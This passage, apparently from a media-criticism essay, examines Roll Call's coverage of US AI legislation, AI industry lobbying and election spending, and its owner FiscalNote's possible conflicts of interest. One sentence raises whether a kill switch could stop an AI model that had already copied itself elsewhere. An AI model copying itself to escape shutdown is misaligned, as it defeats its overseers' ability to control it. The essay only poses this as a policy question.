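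The annual defense policy bill is another possible route, since Congress passes one nearly every year and members try to attach other proposals to it. In December 2025 negotiators left preemption of state AI laws out of that year's bill despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The House passed its next version on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's was stalled, MeriTalk reported. The AI proposals closest to joining the Senate bill that month were three measures to limit China's access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Senators planned to include them, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office.

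### Who gets quoted, and how much they explain

Roll Call's 2026 stories quote members of both parties and usually include someone with doubts about a bill. The kill switch story is an exception. It quotes the two sponsors and two supporters, Carson and Steinhauser, who had criticized the Obernolte-Trahan draft in June. Roll Call made clear that their comments came from prepared statements. Carson's group had endorsed the bill before its introduction, in a press release by MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The story also quotes OpenAI and Anthropic, but only on their own recent troubles, so nobody quoted says whether the bill would work.

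Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) benefits from outside expertise. It covered a Senate hearing on a bill by Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Four witnesses described gaps in current data. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said hiring of young workers in fields exposed to AI might have begun to slow before the major AI models came out, so AI may not be the whole cause. Her argument appears in her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026).

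But those experts were the subcommittee's witnesses. The panel largely played down the risk of mass unemployment, and Roll Call quoted nobody more worried from outside the hearing. Banks's office reprinted Roll Call's story on its website the next day.

Roll Call can cover ideas as well as votes. After the Senate's AI roadmap mostly avoided existential risks, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported on a proposal by Mitt Romney and three other senators for federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In April 2026, Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) examined the argument that regulation would let China win, and reported that Republican Blake Moore of Utah worried the phrase was losing its force. Johnson and Cruz both used a version of it in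 September.

Roll Call has a good case for concentrating on procedure. Many of its readers work on legislation and can get technical explanations elsewhere, but few other outlets will ask Barrasso about the Senate's schedule or notice that "federalized" means preempted. Roll Call also had the more accurate headline in September because it followed leaders closely.

The case against this coverage is that some of its readers have to judge whether a bill is good, which for safety bills is often a technical question. A congressional aide who read only Roll Call's July story would know the penalties for not having a kill switch, but not whether a kill switch could stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. An interview with one security researcher would have helped a lot.

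## How do they cover AI lobbying, and what is their owner's stake?

### The missing stories about lobbying money

Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and other Washington outlets cover the reports almost at once. On April 21, 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put first-quarter spending at $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, a record for each. In July, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, bringing its half-year total above its total for all of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta led the large technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*,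 from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, also covered that quarter.

Roll Call doesn't seem to write stories about AI companies' lobbying reports. About a dozen searches turned up none, and its list of Mollenkamp's articles from April to October has no headline on the subject. CQ may well cover the reports for subscribers, many of whom would like to know what their competitors spend.

CQ Roll Call used to have a specialist lobbying reporter, Kate Ackley, who covered the subject for years, including some after FiscalNote bought the company. She now works for Bloomberg Government, a competing subscription service, and helped report its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), which calculated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025.

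The closest thing to coverage of AI lobbying in Roll Call's free content is a passage in its campaign newsletter, *At the Races*. On June 18, Altimari and McIntire (2026) profiled the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's safety law for frontier models. Outside groups had spent more than $32 million on the race, nearly twice what the four leading candidates together had raised by early June. The newsletter reported that groups tied to the AI industry had spent heavily both for and against Bores, but it didn't name them or give amounts.

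It did give figures for two other groups. One, backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, had spent $10.4 million supporting Bores's rival Micah Lasher, and another had spent $2.2 million opposing Lasher. That leaves more than $19 million that readers couldn't attribute to anyone. The names and amounts would have been in public filings, so leaving them out was a choice about space or effort.

The newsletter also missed a connection to Roll Call's own reporting from two weeks earlier, which showed that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would override the New York law. Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by AI investors and executives, had publicly made Bores, the law's sponsor, its first target. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the committee's offshoot, Build American AI, was set up to run ads for federal rather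 than state regulation. The same network was therefore trying to defeat Bores and campaigning for the kind of federal rules that could replace his law. Roll Call reported the two parts of this story separately and did not name the network.

### What the filings contain

Reporters who write about AI money mostly use the following documents.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
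| Quarterly lobbying report, filed with Congress | Total spending or fees, the lobbyists' names, the subjects, and which chambers and agencies they contacted | Spending on each subject, which members they met, and often which side they took |
| Super PAC report, filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Donors, and payments for or against each candidate | The people behind a nonprofit that donates |
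| Nonprofit's annual tax return | Total income and spending, months after the year ends | Donors' names |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has to name its donors, but Build American AI, a nonprofit, does not. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, does not disclose its donors either, although Anthropic has disclosed its own gift. Brad Carson, the safety advocate whom Roll Call has quoted on several bills, is one of Public First Action's founders.

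Meta's $5.9 million lobbying total covers everything it lobbied on, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it concerned AI. *Generative Influence*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, instead counts the lobbyists on House lobbying reports from 2020 through 2025 that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. This count is useful for seeing who is involved, but a lobbyist who raised AI in one meeting counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Bloomberg Government's $130 million total has a similar weakness, because lobbying firms don't have to divide a client's fee by subject.

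Election spending is also hard to add up. *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Representative Lieu's office, found that the two biggest AI committees had raised more than $200 million and had put at least $44 million into 40 races for Congress by the end of June. Four months later, a Newsweek article, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), put spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million for the whole cycle. The later figure is lower, probably in part because Newsweek counted AI skeptics separately, while CNBC's two committees may be on opposite sides. Newsweek also left out nonprofits and called its total "the tip of the iceberg." A reporter who cited the $29 million without these qualifications would give readers a rather poor idea of total spending.

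Some kinds of influence hardly appear in lobbying filings. A report names only people who meet the legal definition of a lobbyist, which generally means spending at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Chief executives rarely qualify. When Trump had lunch with the heads of Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic on September 29, Roll Call was there and reported that Speaker Johnson came out praising the industry's "statement of principles." Roll Call covers this part of lobbying well, and readers learn much more from it about why no bill was moving than they would from a quarterly spending total. But this reporting is most useful alongside lobbying spending figures, and readers are likely to get both only if they also read Axios or Bloomberg Government.

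### What FiscalNote sells

FiscalNote makes its money from the people who take part in these disputes. Its main product, PolicyNote, uses AI to track policy and includes reporting from CQ and Roll Call. It also sells VoterVoice, grassroots campaign software that a trade association or charity can use to get its members to write to their legislators about a bill. Both sides of a dispute can buy either product.

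VoterVoice makes the gap in the lobbying coverage more awkward. Federal law generally doesn't require groups to report what they spend on urging the public to contact Congress, so much of the activity VoterVoice supports never appears in lobbying reports. A good story on AI lobbying would have to examine these campaigns, and Roll Call's reporters might find that some of the people running them were their owner's customers.

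FiscalNote has worked with AI companies for years. In March 2023 it was among the first dozen or so partners for OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot fetch information from outside services. Other partners included Expedia and Instacart. FiscalNote was already doing business with OpenAI when Roll Call covered Sam Altman's Senate testimony that May. In March 2026 FiscalNote announced a new integration with ChatGPT and a connection that lets AI agents, including those built by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, use its data. All four companies have a large stake in the bills that Roll Call reports on.

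These arrangements give FiscalNote another way to reach customers and give the AI companies a source of policy data, but they don't make FiscalNote an investor in those companies. FiscalNote needs the new business. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $19.6 million, of which $18.8 million came from subscriptions. The New York Stock Exchange has delisted its shares, which now trade over the counter, so it probably finds it harder to raise money. It has sold FrontierView, which provides research on foreign markets, and cut its workforce by 25 percent, which it linked to its use of AI. These figures are for the whole company and don't show whether CQ Roll Call makes or loses money.

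### The newsroom's dispute with the company

CQ Roll Call's journalists voted to form a union, the CQ Roll Call Guild, which has been negotiating a contract with the company. On April 1, 2026, the company laid off four guild members. The guild alleges that the layoffs were unlawful. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints, would normally decide that question. An employer bargaining with a union generally can't change working conditions on its own, though much depends on the details.

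The contract could affect coverage as well as pay. Union contracts commonly require a company to show good cause before firing someone, which would give some protection to a reporter whose story the owner disliked. FiscalNote promised editorial independence when it bought the publications in 2018, but the company was growing then and had a different chief executive. Reporters may not want to rely on that promise now that four of their colleagues have just lost their jobs.

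### Does the owner have a conflict of interest?

FiscalNote, which owns Roll Call and CQ, has money at stake in what happens to AI companies, but it isn't obvious which outcome would benefit it. It wants OpenAI and Anthropic to keep sending it customers, and rules that slowed down their products could hurt its own. But chatbots that can read and summarize bills could also compete with FiscalNote, which charges for tracking and summarizing them, so it might benefit if AI companies were a little less capable.

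FiscalNote also profits from legislative activity, because companies have more reason to pay for PolicyNote and VoterVoice when Congress has 50 live AI bills than when it has stopped trying to legislate on AI. This would be a reason to exaggerate a bill's prospects, but Roll Call's cautious reporting in September 2026 is evidence against such exaggeration.

The argument also depends on FiscalNote having some power over what reporters write. It clearly does, at least indirectly, because it sets the newsroom's budget and decides on layoffs. If it left a lobbying reporter's job unfilled for ordinary financial reasons, stories about its customers would become rarer even if no one intended that.

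The standard reply is that subscribers on all sides pay for accuracy, and that a lobbyist who misses a vote because CQ got the date wrong will cancel. FiscalNote's accounts give this some support. Subscriptions bring in about 96 percent of revenue, and everything else, including advertising, came to only $0.8 million in the second quarter. An AI company would therefore have little leverage if it threatened to pull its ads from Roll Call.

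I find this reply convincing for votes, amendments and schedules, which subscribers can check and act on.

CQ has less commercial incentive to cover its own subscribers, since few trade associations pay for it to read about their own spending. Corporate interests also outnumber others among its likely customers. Public Citizen found that 91 of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were corporations or corporate trade groups.

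A conflict of this kind is a reason to look for slanted coverage, but it isn't evidence of slant. Roll Call's AI stories have faults, but they don't consistently help AI companies. Its trusting account of Altman's 2023 testimony suited OpenAI, but its one-sided story on the kill switch bill did not. In the September 29 story, Roll Call quoted Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves. An owner who wanted to please Anthropic would probably have preferred to omit the quote.

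These stories are too few to rule out a slant. A proper test would compare a large sample from before and after the March 2026 announcement, and would examine which subjects Roll Call passed over as well as the tone of what it published. The shortage of lobbying stories would also be worth including. The owner's interests might explain it, but a small staff and a paywall would explain it just as well.

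### What Roll Call discloses

Roll Call has disclosed its owner's interest in at least one other policy dispute. In May 2026 it covered hearings on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Roll Call's *Tensions over prediction markets dominate Senate hearing* (2026) described senators as largely unmoved by the industry's argument that this isn't gambling. A Roll Call story that quotes two of the panel's senators, and is probably the same one, ends by disclosing that FiscalNote, the paper's owner, "has announced a product expansion into political prediction markets." The short notice gives no details of the product.

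It is less clear whether Roll Call does the same for AI. Altimari and McIntire's newsletter has no such notice, but it names no AI company, so it may not have needed one. The September 29 story doesn't mention FiscalNote where it introduces Anthropic's chief executive, but a notice could still appear at the end, as it did in the prediction markets story.

A story about a bill that would regulate OpenAI or Anthropic directly seems to call for the same one-sentence notice as a story about prediction markets, since FiscalNote announced its ChatGPT integration as a product in its own right, much as it announced its move into prediction markets. A story on the Banks-Hickenlooper bill on AI and layoffs seems to call for one too, because FiscalNote has linked its own job cuts to AI. There is still a reasonable argument for treating the two subjects differently. FiscalNote was entering the prediction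 markets business just as senators debated how to regulate it, whereas thousands of companies connect their products to ChatGPT, and readers would soon ignore a notice on every AI story.
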